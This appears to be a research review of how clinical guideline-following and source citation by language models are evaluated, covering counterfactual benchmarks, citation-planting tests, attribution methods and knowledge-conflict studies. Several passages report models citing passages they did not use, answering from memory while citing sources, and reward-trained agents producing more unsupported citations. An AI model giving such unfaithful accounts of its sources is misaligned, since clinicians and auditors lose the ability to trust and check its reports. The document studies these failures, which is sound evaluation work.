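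One rule is to reduce the dose of immediate-release tramadol, an opioid painkiller, in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL/min. The patient is a 73-year-old man with back pain, and the question is which of four painkillers needs a lower dose because of his kidneys. In the pair below, the creatinine clearance of 52 is from the benchmark and the 25 is invented.

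| Creatinine clearance | Does the rule apply? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 52 mL/min | No | None of the above |
| 25 mL/min | Yes | Tramadol |

A model that always chose tramadol would get one of these two questions right. Pair accuracy gives it no credit for that:

*Pair accuracy: the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly.*

Across 28 models, mean accuracy fell from 63.6% on the fixed cases to 45.1% on the questions with changed facts, and every model's accuracy dropped. The two sets cover somewhat different rules, which may explain part of the drop. Pair accuracy is the cleaner measure because it compares nearly identical patients. It averaged 20.0% over 89 pairs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 48.3% of pairs right and answered 69.9% of the changed-fact questions correctly. If its two answers in each pair were unrelated, it would get about 49% of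 pairs right (0.699 squared), almost exactly its actual score.

Models were better at raising a warning when a rule applied (57.7%) than at withdrawing it when the rule didn't (37.1%). When they should have withdrawn a warning but answered wrongly, their explanations still mentioned the changed fact 85.6% of the time. One model, Lingshu-32B, gave an explanation that noted the tramadol patient's clearance of 52 and identified "None of the above" as correct, but then returned to a general concern about tramadol and weak kidneys. The model answered tramadol. Mentioning the right fact in an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the fact determined the answer, and the same may be true of citing the right rule.

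This tendency may be fading in stronger models, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly better at withdrawing warnings (77.9%) than at raising them (74.6%). The questions also don't include the rules, so the models had to rely on memory. A model that had learned a more cautious limit from another source would be marked wrong. A hospital system that puts the rule in the prompt might do better.

Shen, Cao and colleagues did supply the guideline text in a similar test. They took 100 cases from guidelines they had kept out of training and made two edits to each, one that should change the recommended action and one that shouldn't. The table shows results for a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and two versions they trained further.

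| Model | Correct action, all 300 versions | Both correct when the action should change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7% | 35% |
| Trained on answers written from guideline text | 64.3% | 41% |
| MedGuideX, trained on answers from the programs | 68.3% | 51% |

Training on the programs' answers helped most on pairs where the action should change, but MedGuideX still failed on about half of them. Two language models also judged whether its written reasoning supported the correct action. One accepted the reasoning in 58.9% of the answers and the other in 60.1%, so roughly one in eight of its correct actions came with reasoning that a judge rejected.

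GPT-6.1 Sol wrote both the cases and the reference actions for this test. A medical expert reviewed 50 of its verdicts on the reasoning and agreed with 47, but that review did not cover the reference actions. The paper's main result, a rise in average accuracy from 53.29% to 58.85%, comes from four benchmarks that mostly measure diagnosis, so it is weak evidence that the model follows guidelines.

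### Test patients written from the system's own tree

*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts a guideline into a decision tree. GPT-4o then works through the tree by answering yes-or-no questions about the patient. The team tested the system on 323 invented patients with headaches, back pain or possible prostate cancer.

A language model wrote these test patients from the same trees that supplied the reference answers. If a tree misstated the guideline, the patient and the reference answer could contain the same mistake, and the system would still score full marks. The researchers reduced this risk by checking the trees by hand, and three clinicians reviewed 30 of the patients.

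Deng and colleagues report F1, which combines precision P (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct) and recall R (the share of true positives that it finds):

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

The system found every patient who needed a referral, for a recall of 1.00 in all three conditions. All 99 back pain patients needed a referral, so a program that referred everybody would also have scored 1.00 for that condition. Of the 128 headache patients, 30 didn't need a referral, and the reported precision of 0.82 implies that the system referred about 21 or 22 of them. It often misinterpreted phrases such as "no red flag symptoms" and referred the patient as a precaution.

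Choosing the right pathway was harder, with F1 scores of 0.44 for headache in the results table (0.47 in the abstract), 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer. The prostate guideline relies heavily on blood test limits, which are easier to apply than descriptions of symptoms. The prostate result is therefore encouraging for rules like K-07, whose trigger is mostly numeric. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well handle "no red flag symptoms" correctly, so the headache result in particular needs retesting.

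### Antibiotics for pneumonia in two hospitals

*Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (2026) used the records of 331 pneumonia patients from two Beijing hospitals. Two respiratory physicians reviewed the records, including the original antibiotic orders, and chose a reference regimen for each patient. The paper's system gives a language model five similar past cases with their antibiotics, information from published guidelines, and rules written by clinicians.

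The researchers calculated an F1 score for each patient's list of recommended drugs, then averaged the scores. If the system recommends two antibiotics and the reference contains only one of them, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. With DeepSeek-V3, the system scored 0.811 on 70 test patients from the first hospital and 0.861 on 98 from the second. The same model without the added material scored 0.491 and 0.416. When the dose, route and frequency also had to match, the full system scored 0.754 and 0.850.

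This is a large improvement, but the guidelines may not account for most of it. At the first hospital, F1 fell to 0.716 without the similar cases, 0.743 without the clinicians' rules and 0.784 without the guideline information. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking of the three is uncertain. If the similar cases helped most, the system may have scored well partly by imitating how the hospital's doctors prescribe. Imitation would raise its score because the physicians who set the reference regimens could see those doctors' orders.

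The higher score at the second hospital may reflect easier cases. Quinolones, a class of antibiotics, made up 72% of prescriptions there, and the researchers note that the drug combinations were simpler. A useful baseline would be the score of a program that always recommended the most common quinolone.

Physicians also reviewed 45 of the system's errors. They considered 43 safe but suboptimal and two potentially unsafe, both because the system had not adequately accounted for liver or kidney function.

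### Acceptable alternatives and justified deviations

F1 weights those 43 errors and the two dangerous ones equally. It would also penalise a plan that differed from the reference but was just as good. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), neurologists could accept the model's treatment, the physician's, both or neither. They accepted the model's in 104 of 120 judgments. Scoring against the physician's choice alone would have counted every acceptable alternative as an error.

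Evaluators can allow for this by asking whether each mismatched proposal could still be appropriate for the patient. In *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (2026), a study of breast cancer team meetings, raters answer this question on the scoring form when a model's proposal differs from the team's plan. This takes clinicians' time, but only for the mismatches.

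A yes-or-no score counts every departure from the guideline as non-adherence, even when the guideline is wrong for the patient. *Guideline adherence and implementation of tumor board therapy recommendations* lists reasons doctors depart from cancer guidelines, including patients' wishes, other illnesses, enrolment in a trial, unavailable treatments and outdated guidelines. *Nonadherence to Multimodality Cancer Treatment Guidelines in the United States* points out that doctors also deviate for bad reasons, such as not knowing the guideline.

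Researchers who study clinicians have had to deal with this problem for years. One solution is to leave justified deviations out of the denominator:

*Raw adherence = F / E*

*Corrected adherence = F / (E − J)*

Raw adherence is the share of eligible patients whose care followed the guideline. Corrected adherence excludes patients whose care deviated from it for a justified reason. If care followed the guideline for 70 of 100 patients and 20 of the others had a good reason not to, raw adherence is 70% and corrected adherence is 87.5%. *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool on child healthcare professionals' response*, a trial concerning suspected child abuse, corrected for intentional deviations and found higher adherence than the investigators had expected from earlier research. The correction depends on who decides which deviations are justified, and a lenient reviewer can give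 almost any department a high score.

Studies also differ in how much of a guideline a clinician has to follow to count as adherent. According to *Measuring guideline adherence in physiotherapy*, some require every recommended item, while others set the threshold at 75% or 80%. *Evaluating Antibiotic Treatment Guideline Adherence to Ongoing Antibiotic Stewardship* required the drug, dose and duration all to match the guideline, and assessors then reviewed the charts of patients whose treatment deviated. A model's benchmark score may therefore measure something quite different from a hospital's audit score, even if both are 80%.

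Invented patients mostly don't reveal the problem, because the people who write them tend to include only facts that the guideline mentions. Suppose a patient meets the trigger for K-07 but also takes spironolactone, a drug that raises potassium. A careful doctor might withhold the extra potassium, even though K-07 doesn't mention spironolactone. A benchmark built from K-07 would probably never include this patient, and if it did, it would mark the careful answer wrong.

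### Agreement with guidelines the model never read

A model can also agree with a guideline it has never seen. Tan and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-4o followed recommendations published after its release. Some of the advice had carried over from earlier editions, such as yearly flu vaccination for everyone aged six months or older. Some was already in older medical literature or needed only ordinary tact, such as gently encouraging a reluctant gambler to seek help. In one case the judge was too lenient, giving GPT-4o credit for mentioning "immunotherapy" when the guideline recommended the drug tebentafusp for a rare eye cancer.

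The pneumonia study has a similar weakness. Its guidelines are public, and one, a national guideline, dates from 2016, so the models may have learned some of the content in training. The researchers suggest testing with recently updated guidelines or a hospital's own pathways. A local rule with an unusual dose, such as K-07, would be especially useful.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which would probably score higher on most of the benchmarks. But those models have likely also memorized more public guidelines, so a decision that matches a guideline would be even weaker evidence that the model used the text in the prompt.

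## Experiments on citations: whether the model used the source it names

Researchers test whether a model used the source it cites by changing something in the prompt or inside the model and observing the effect on the answer and its citations.

### The planting test

One such experiment checks how easily a few stray words can attract a citation. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from several retrieved passages and cites them.
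2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited sentence and paste them into a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence.
3. They run the model again with the same question and instructions, and check whether it now cites the altered passage for that sentence.

The passage that the model originally cited stays in the prompt unchanged, so a model that cites the passage it took the answer from would be unlikely to change its citation.

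In one example from *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of another passage, a plot summary of a Batman television episode that had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

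### What the 57% counts

Wallat and colleagues introduced this test in December 2024. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer, and the model received five Wikipedia passages for each. The planted statements, such as "Emperor penguin", were only two to four tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The results depended heavily on where the researchers planted these statements.

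| Document that received the words | Altered prompts | Model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| One the model had rated relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The paper's abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. That figure seems to be the share of altered prompts in which the model cited the planted document, counting only those where it repeated the old statement. After the change, the old statement reappeared in only 63% to 70% of the new answers. The 12% appears to be calculated the same way, since it is 116 out of 936, and 936 is about 70% of 1,344. As a share of all 702 prompts, the 57% would be roughly 36% to 40%. Neither the 57% nor the adjusted figure measures how often Command R+ cites a source it didn't use when the passages are unaltered.

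The way Command R+ works may also have raised the rate. It first predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, then writes an answer without citations, and finally writes the answer again with citations. The wording is largely settled by that last step, and the model may only be matching a document to it.

### A control without planted words

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of questions and added a control, in which the model gets the same prompt without the planted words. Subtracting the control gives the part of the effect that the words caused:

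*Attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)*

For each of 371 cited sentences from Natural Questions, they planted words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. The model moved its citation to the altered passage in 52 cases and cited that passage in none of the 371 controls. The attributable rate is 52/371 − 0/371, or 14.0% (95% interval 10.4% to 17.8%). The control count is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and because the software always chose the most probable next token, the model repeated its original answer.

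The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Khan and Bhuyan chose only passages that the answer already cited, so the citation rate without planted words was 100%. With planted words, the rate was between 79% and 90%, counting a citation of the altered passage anywhere in the new answer. The rate was high because of how they chose the passages, and planting words lowered it by 10 to 21 percentage points.

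A stricter count of only the citations attached to the sentence in question still gives an attributable rate of 10.6% to 19.7% for these passages, but three of the four question sets had too few cases for a reliable estimate. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues found also comes from passages the model had cited for something else. They describe looking for citations of the planted statement itself, so the same artefact doesn't obviously explain their result.

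Khan and Bhuyan also scored every case, whether or not the old words came back. Even when they planted nothing, the four words they would have planted reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers, because the model tends to repeat itself. So the reappearance of a statement doesn't show that the planted copy had any effect.

### Training a model to answer correctly

Developers increasingly train search agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its final answer is correct. Khan and Bhuyan compared the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three agents that other teams had trained from it this way. All four models received the same five passages for each question. The table shows the attributable rate for passages that the answer did not cite.

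| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training did not measurably make the citations harder to move. The only statistically significant difference was for R-Search on RAGTruth, where the trained agent did 3.0 points worse than the original. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven points, which makes a large improvement unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. The lack of a clear improvement isn't surprising, because the reward depends on the answer and doesn't penalize citing the wrong passage.

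The agents normally run their own searches but couldn't here, which may have affected how they cited. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions set, compared with 30% for the original model. If it skipped the questions that were hardest to cite sources for, its rate would have been worse had it answered them.

The rates were low on RAGTruth, where the passages come from the web instead of Wikipedia and the answers are longer. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences matters. A rate measured on encyclopedia questions may be a poor guide to the rate on hospital protocols, which could be higher or lower.

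### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia-based questions. (Over all three sets, the original model's total is 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight.)

The test supports a weaker claim, because the planting puts words from the answer into the altered passage. A model that cites this passage might just be following the instruction to use the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility and did not check the flagged cases by hand.

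The 14% shows that a few matching words are sometimes enough to attract a citation, even with the real source still in the prompt. The share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower than 14%. A citation can move even if the first answer used its source, since the model could have used the passage about Ledger in both runs and mislabelled it in the second. A citation that stays the same may still be post-rationalized.

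### Looking inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce the citation. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers build on. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two slightly different prompts and copy the activations of one component from one run into the other. If the output changes, that component carries information that matters for the result.

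They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. One prompt included a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and the other an irrelevant fact with the same sentence structure. After the answer, they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop:

*Score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)*

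Each term is the strength of that preference in one run. Suppose it is +4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one, and copying one component into the irrelevant run raises it from −4 to −2. The score is then 2/8, so that component restores a quarter of the difference. (These numbers are invented, but individual components in the middle layers typically restored 10% to 30%.)

The citation depended on many components working together, and disrupting one of them could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour. Copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Apparently, the model marks a name in the question as one that has already appeared in the document, and whether it cites depends heavily on that mark. The activations at the answer itself were not among the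 most influential.

Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were correct. This fits the researchers' suggestion that citing can run alongside answering as a partly separate process.

However, they did not map how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. The detailed analysis covers one model with 8 billion parameters and prompts with a single one-sentence document. Matching names also works well in that setting, because the irrelevant document was normally about something else. A harder test would use an irrelevant document about Uganda. Similar hospital rules, such as K-07 and K-11, would be just as hard, since matching names can't tell them apart.

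### Removing a passage

Another approach ignores the model's citations and measures each passage's influence directly. The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and checks how much less probable the original answer becomes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score for passage i as:

*Influence of i = log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except i)*

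In an invented example, a model writes "20 mmol" with a probability of 0.90 when K-07 is in the prompt and 0.05 when it isn't. The influence of K-07 is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. If K-07 prescribed the usual 40 mmol, the probability of writing "40 mmol" might be 0.90 with K-07 and 0.85 without it, and the influence would be only 0.06. The model might have used K-07 just as much in both cases, but in the second it would probably have written the same dose without it.

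Duplicated information, such as yesterday's order in the chart, causes a similar problem, because removing either copy may change almost nothing.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random combinations of passages instead. For each combination, they record the probability of the original answer. They then fit a linear model that predicts this probability, on a logit scale, from which passages were present:

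*logit p(answer) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d*

Here v is 1 if a passage is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight w is that passage's influence. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few passages matter. This reduces the number of reruns needed. In one example, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences. With Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite predicted the effect of removing text better than similarity of meaning or the model's attention weights did.

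Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. If a model misreads K-07 and recommends 200 mmol, no rule supports the recommendation. Removing K-07 could still identify it as the cause, which would be useful to a hospital investigating the error.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation these methods need, for example by reusing earlier calculations or running a smaller model as a stand-in. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) also mentions training that rewards a model for citations whose removal affects its answer. Such training would address the gap in the reward that Khan and Bhuyan identified.

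### Do models cite the passages that matter?

In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the sources a model cites with those that influence its answer. They used 400 questions about long documents, each with 15 extracts, some of them images. After the model answered, they asked it which extracts it had relied on. They then hid extracts and measured how much more the log-probability of the answer fell than when they hid the same number at random.

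Hiding the two extracts that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B cited most lowered the figure by 0.184 per token. Hiding the two that leave-one-out ranked highest lowered it twice as much, by 0.368. The gap was much smaller for single sentences, where hiding the model's own citation lowered the figure by 0.349 and hiding leave-one-out's top choice lowered it by 0.404. The sentence result is more relevant to clinicians, who usually check one recommendation against one rule. It is fairly reassuring, because on average the cited extract did matter to the sentence.

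An average can hide cases in which the model answered from memory. To find these, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a date or number in all the retrieved passages with a false one. If the model still gave the original value, they classed the claim as coming from memory. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify fell into this group. In one case, the altered passages gave 1866 as the year the Seljuk Empire began, but the model answered 1037, the true date, and still cited two of the passages.

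The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to the claims they took from the passages. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no help in distinguishing the two kinds of claim.

Abbas and colleagues offer several reasons why their rates are lower than those of Wallat and colleagues. The planting test measures whether a model attaches a citation to a passage without real support, while theirs measures whether an answer stays the same when the evidence changes. Their early results were also too high because they had changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read the true date in a heading. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also depends on how implausible the false value is, and it fell to 4.6% when the dates were only two to five years off.

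They then tested whether removal methods could identify the claims the model had made from memory. Leave-one-out did only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. ContextCite, tested on one model, scored about chance, at 0.51. Removing a passage shows how much it contributed to the probability of an answer, but not whether the model took the answer from it.

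The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79, but at most 45% of the claims they flagged came from memory. These methods also need the model's token probabilities, which the leading commercial models don't provide. A hospital using one of those models would have to rerun the prompt many times and count the answers.

### The nearest medical experiments

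Nobody seems to have published a planting test on citations of clinical guidelines or hospital protocols, or a test that removes the cited rule and checks whether the recommendation changes. A few studies come close.

*MedAgent-R1* substituted irrelevant text for all the evidence that a medical search agent had retrieved. The researchers had trained three versions of the agent from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

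| Training | Accuracy with its own evidence | Accuracy with irrelevant evidence | Claims without a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 16.5% |
| Examples, then rewards for correct answers | 74.6% | 69.4% | 31.8% |
| Examples, then rewards for correct answers with supported claims | 75.1% | 58.5% | 4.7% |

In an experiment with an agent that ran its own searches, rewarding only correct answers nearly doubled the share of claims without a supporting citation. Khan and Bhuyan found little change from similar training, but they counted citations that moved when the passages were fixed, not unsupported claims. Neither experiment found that rewarding correct answers improves citations.

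The version trained to support its claims depended most on the evidence, so it was also the least accurate when the evidence was useless. A hospital that trained a model this way would need a reliable router. The experiment replaced everything the agent had retrieved, so it shows that the agent depended on the evidence as a whole, but not whether it depended on the particular source it cited for a claim. The researchers say that they measure whether evidence supports the claims, not whether it caused the decision.

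In the expert evaluation by Kim and colleagues, when the search found a required fact and GPT-4o cited the passage, retrieval raised the share of answers containing the fact from 63.7% to 66.8%. When the search found the fact but GPT-4o didn't cite the passage, retrieval lowered the share from 63.2% to 58.8%. This pattern is consistent with models citing what they use, but it is an observed association. It could also arise because a model that includes a fact from memory has more reason to cite a passage containing it.

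*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) deleted steps from models' written reasoning on 100 medical exam questions and checked whether the answers changed. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes a study with this design as the closest existing attempt to test whether a model's stated clinical reasoning is faithful. The design does not test whether the model used the sources it cites.

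The closest experiment with explicit rules comes from outside medicine. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) asked five models to judge whether cases complied with regulations or platform policies, then deleted the rule and asked again. Only about 5% of the verdicts changed. The four general-purpose models were 90% to 92% accurate with the rule, and their accuracy stayed within four points of that without it.

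Many cases were probably clear enough to judge without a rule, so this result doesn't prove that the models ignored the rules. Sadhu and colleagues attribute it more to easy cases than to general neglect.

### Would hospital rules behave differently?

Most of these experiments used encyclopedia questions and models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. Newer models may be less easily swayed by irrelevant text. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), which did not involve citations, tested seven models on requests governed by written rules. Four tended to follow the recorded outcomes of similar past cases, but the researchers detected no such tendency in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

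An unusual local rule makes reliance on memory easier to notice and may also make it rarer. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 13.2% of cases where it could produce the value without seeing any passages, and in 2.9% of cases where it couldn't.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether short identifiers and a closed list of rules make citations more or less faithful. Either is plausible. With three short rules in the prompt, the model has fewer chances to pick the wrong one, and code can reject any identifier that the router didn't activate. But if the router passes on only one rule, a model told to cite has no alternative, so the citation carries almost no information. Khan and Bhuyan had a milder version of this problem, because all five passages came from the same document for 37% of their Natural Questions set.

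A hospital may also store a national rule and a local rule that say the same thing. *CITECHOICE* (2026) studied pairs of documents that support the same statement and found that the way a document is presented can change which one the model cites. The recommendation would be the same, but an audit of how often staff or software rely on the local rule could be badly wrong.

The planting test would need some care with short rules, because four extra words hardly change a Wikipedia passage but are a large part of a twenty-word rule. If evaluators pasted "potassium chloride 20 mmol" into K-11, the rule might seem to prescribe that dose, and citing it would be reasonable. They could instead paste the words into an unrelated rule, such as one about wound dressings, and run the same prompt without the added words as a control.

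A model could cite a rule with a descriptive identifier, such as SEPSIS_V1, because the patient's notes mention sepsis, without using the rule's text. To test for this, evaluators could swap the identifiers of the sepsis rule and an unrelated rule, leaving both texts unchanged. If the model still cited SEPSIS_V1 for its antibiotic advice, it would be choosing the citation by its identifier rather than by the rule's text.

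## Experiments that change the rule: whether the recommendation follows

Swapping two rules' identifiers but not their texts tests whether a citation follows the name of a rule. To test whether the recommendation follows the content, evaluators change what the rule prescribes and keep its identifier and the patient's record the same. Shen, Cao and colleagues' benchmark instead changes facts about the patient and keeps the guideline passage fixed. That design can show that a model accounted for poor kidney function, but the model might have learned the kidney-function limit in training instead of reading it in the passage.

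### Why evaluators have to edit the rule

Suppose a neighbouring hospital has a rule like K-07, except that it prescribes the usual 40 mmol. A model recommends 40 mmol for 190 of 200 patients when the rule is in the prompt, and for 188 when evaluators delete it. That doesn't show whether the model used the rule, because its training would supply the same dose. If the evaluators change the dose in the rule to 30 mmol, a model that uses the rule will recommend 30 mmol, and one that ignores it will still recommend 40 mmol.

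Deletion is still useful because it shows how much difference a rule currently makes, which is almost none for the neighbouring hospital. Editing shows whether recommendations will change when the hospital next revises the rule. Evaluators can also replace the whole text with another guideline. This most resembles a real revision, but it changes the wording, the length and several instructions at once.

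The edited dose must be one the model would rarely give otherwise. Changing K-07 from 20 to 40 mmol would be a poor test, because a model that ignored the rule would appear to follow it.

### Altered drug doses

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects, including 249 on drug doses from the reference work UpToDate. Each model answered first from memory and then with the relevant page in the prompt. For the drug questions, they also multiplied the dose on the page by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10.

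One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the page gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page and 30 mg with it. When the researchers changed the dose on the page to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 3 mg or 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg again.

The table shows how often four of the six models followed the page, over all six subjects.

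| Model | Page wrong, memory right | Page right, memory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Models were less likely to adopt a number when it was further from their own answer or when they had been more confident in that answer. Adding four related documents to the prompt also made GPT-4o and Claude Opus follow the page less, which matters because a router usually passes on several rules.

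Wu and colleagues count it as a success when a model keeps a correct answer despite a wrong page, but the same behaviour can be a failure at a hospital with an unusual rule. K-07 prescribes half the dose that probably appeared in many textbooks in a model's training data, so to the model it looks much like one of the altered pages. The first column may therefore be a better guide than the second to how these models would have treated K-07. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

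Results also depend on how coherent the edited text is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies that seem to contradict each other. In one, models answered from memory 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in a passage. In the other, models followed the text 96% of the time when a fluent passage supported the false answer. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. A hospital that changes the dose in K-07 but leaves "20 mmol" in the heading or an explanatory note would therefore probably underestimate how much the recommendation depends on the protocol.

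### Local guidelines and American defaults

The conflict between training and local text is easiest to see where national guidelines disagree. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, wrote 30 cases in which an American guideline conflicted with a French, British, Canadian or European one, for instance over which scan to order. When the prompt named no guideline, OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 each followed the American guideline in 27 of 30 cases. Asking in French made little difference.

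The researchers then told the models which guideline to use. The table shows how often each model followed the non-American one.

| Model | Guideline named | Named, with web search | Named, with full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 36.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.0% | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large | 30.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |

These results also measure how often a model's recommendation depends on the guideline, because each model answered the same case under two conflicting guidelines. When given the full text, o3 followed the American guideline in all 30 cases and the other guideline in 27, so in 27 cases its answer changed to match the text. When given only the guidelines' names, it followed both in at least 4 and at most 11 cases.

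Telling a model to follow the local guideline without supplying it therefore achieves little. But the study is small. The researchers also ran the web-search and full-text tests on the companies' websites and the other tests through developer interfaces, and this difference may account for some of the improvement.

Web search is a weak substitute for the guideline text in newer models too. In the tests by Bergamaschi and colleagues, it raised Gemini models' adherence to recently changed guidance by 4.6 percentage points, but adherence stayed well below the level the models reached with the guideline in the prompt. A hospital's own protocol often isn't on the public web.

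### Revisions that models only partly apply

A model can follow the main change in a revised guideline and still get the details wrong. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 real changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation for each change and evidence from the new guideline. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and fully incorporated the new recommendation.

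| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

The gap between recognising a change and fully incorporating it was widest where one recommendation had replaced another. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of these changes but fully incorporated only 41.1%. Common errors included omitting an important condition and misstating the recommendation's strength. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers, chosen to include many likely failures, and found 144 that didn't fully incorporate the change. They judged 61 of those clinically incorrect.

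Instructing Qwen3-4B to prioritize the revised evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%. The share that fully incorporated the revised evidence hardly changed.

Suppose a hospital changes K-07 to 10 mmol with a recheck after six hours. A model might recommend 10 mmol with a recheck after four hours, and an evaluator who looked only at the dose would count the revision as followed. Scoring each part of the action separately is safer.

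The task was harder than it needs to be in a hospital because the prompt always contained the old recommendation, whereas a hospital can delete the old version of a rule from its protocol store. However, a patient's chart may still contain orders that follow the old version.

### Trials of invented treatments and poisons

In most of these experiments, a model does well if it follows the text it was given. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the text is absurd. Its dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions based on systematic reviews. Each question provides reports of randomised trials and asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another.

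The researchers replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with one of four things:

- an invented word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, usually for a different condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a toxic or illicit substance, such as mustard gas

This produced 809 altered questions. Nine models, ranging from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered them and could always choose "uncertain".

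When the models had no trial reports, they chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones, but when given the reports, they answered almost as if the altered treatments were real. Even when the prompt told them to be sceptical, replacing the real treatments raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. Larger models and a model trained on medical text did no better.

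The models rarely identified the problem in their written reasoning. In one response, a model suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. For toxic substances, up to 80% of responses gave no sign that anything was wrong. Mo and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash flag implausible evidence and added its warnings to the prompts of two smaller models, but the warnings helped only slightly.

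This is good evidence that supplied text can override what a model learned in training, but weaker evidence that the models would recommend mustard gas to a patient. The questions were about what the studies found, so a faithful summary of the altered studies would give the same answer, though a doctor would presumably still flag the mustard gas as a problem. The replacements also left the trial results unchanged, so the experiment doesn't test whether answers follow an altered result.

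### Unusual rules and mistaken ones

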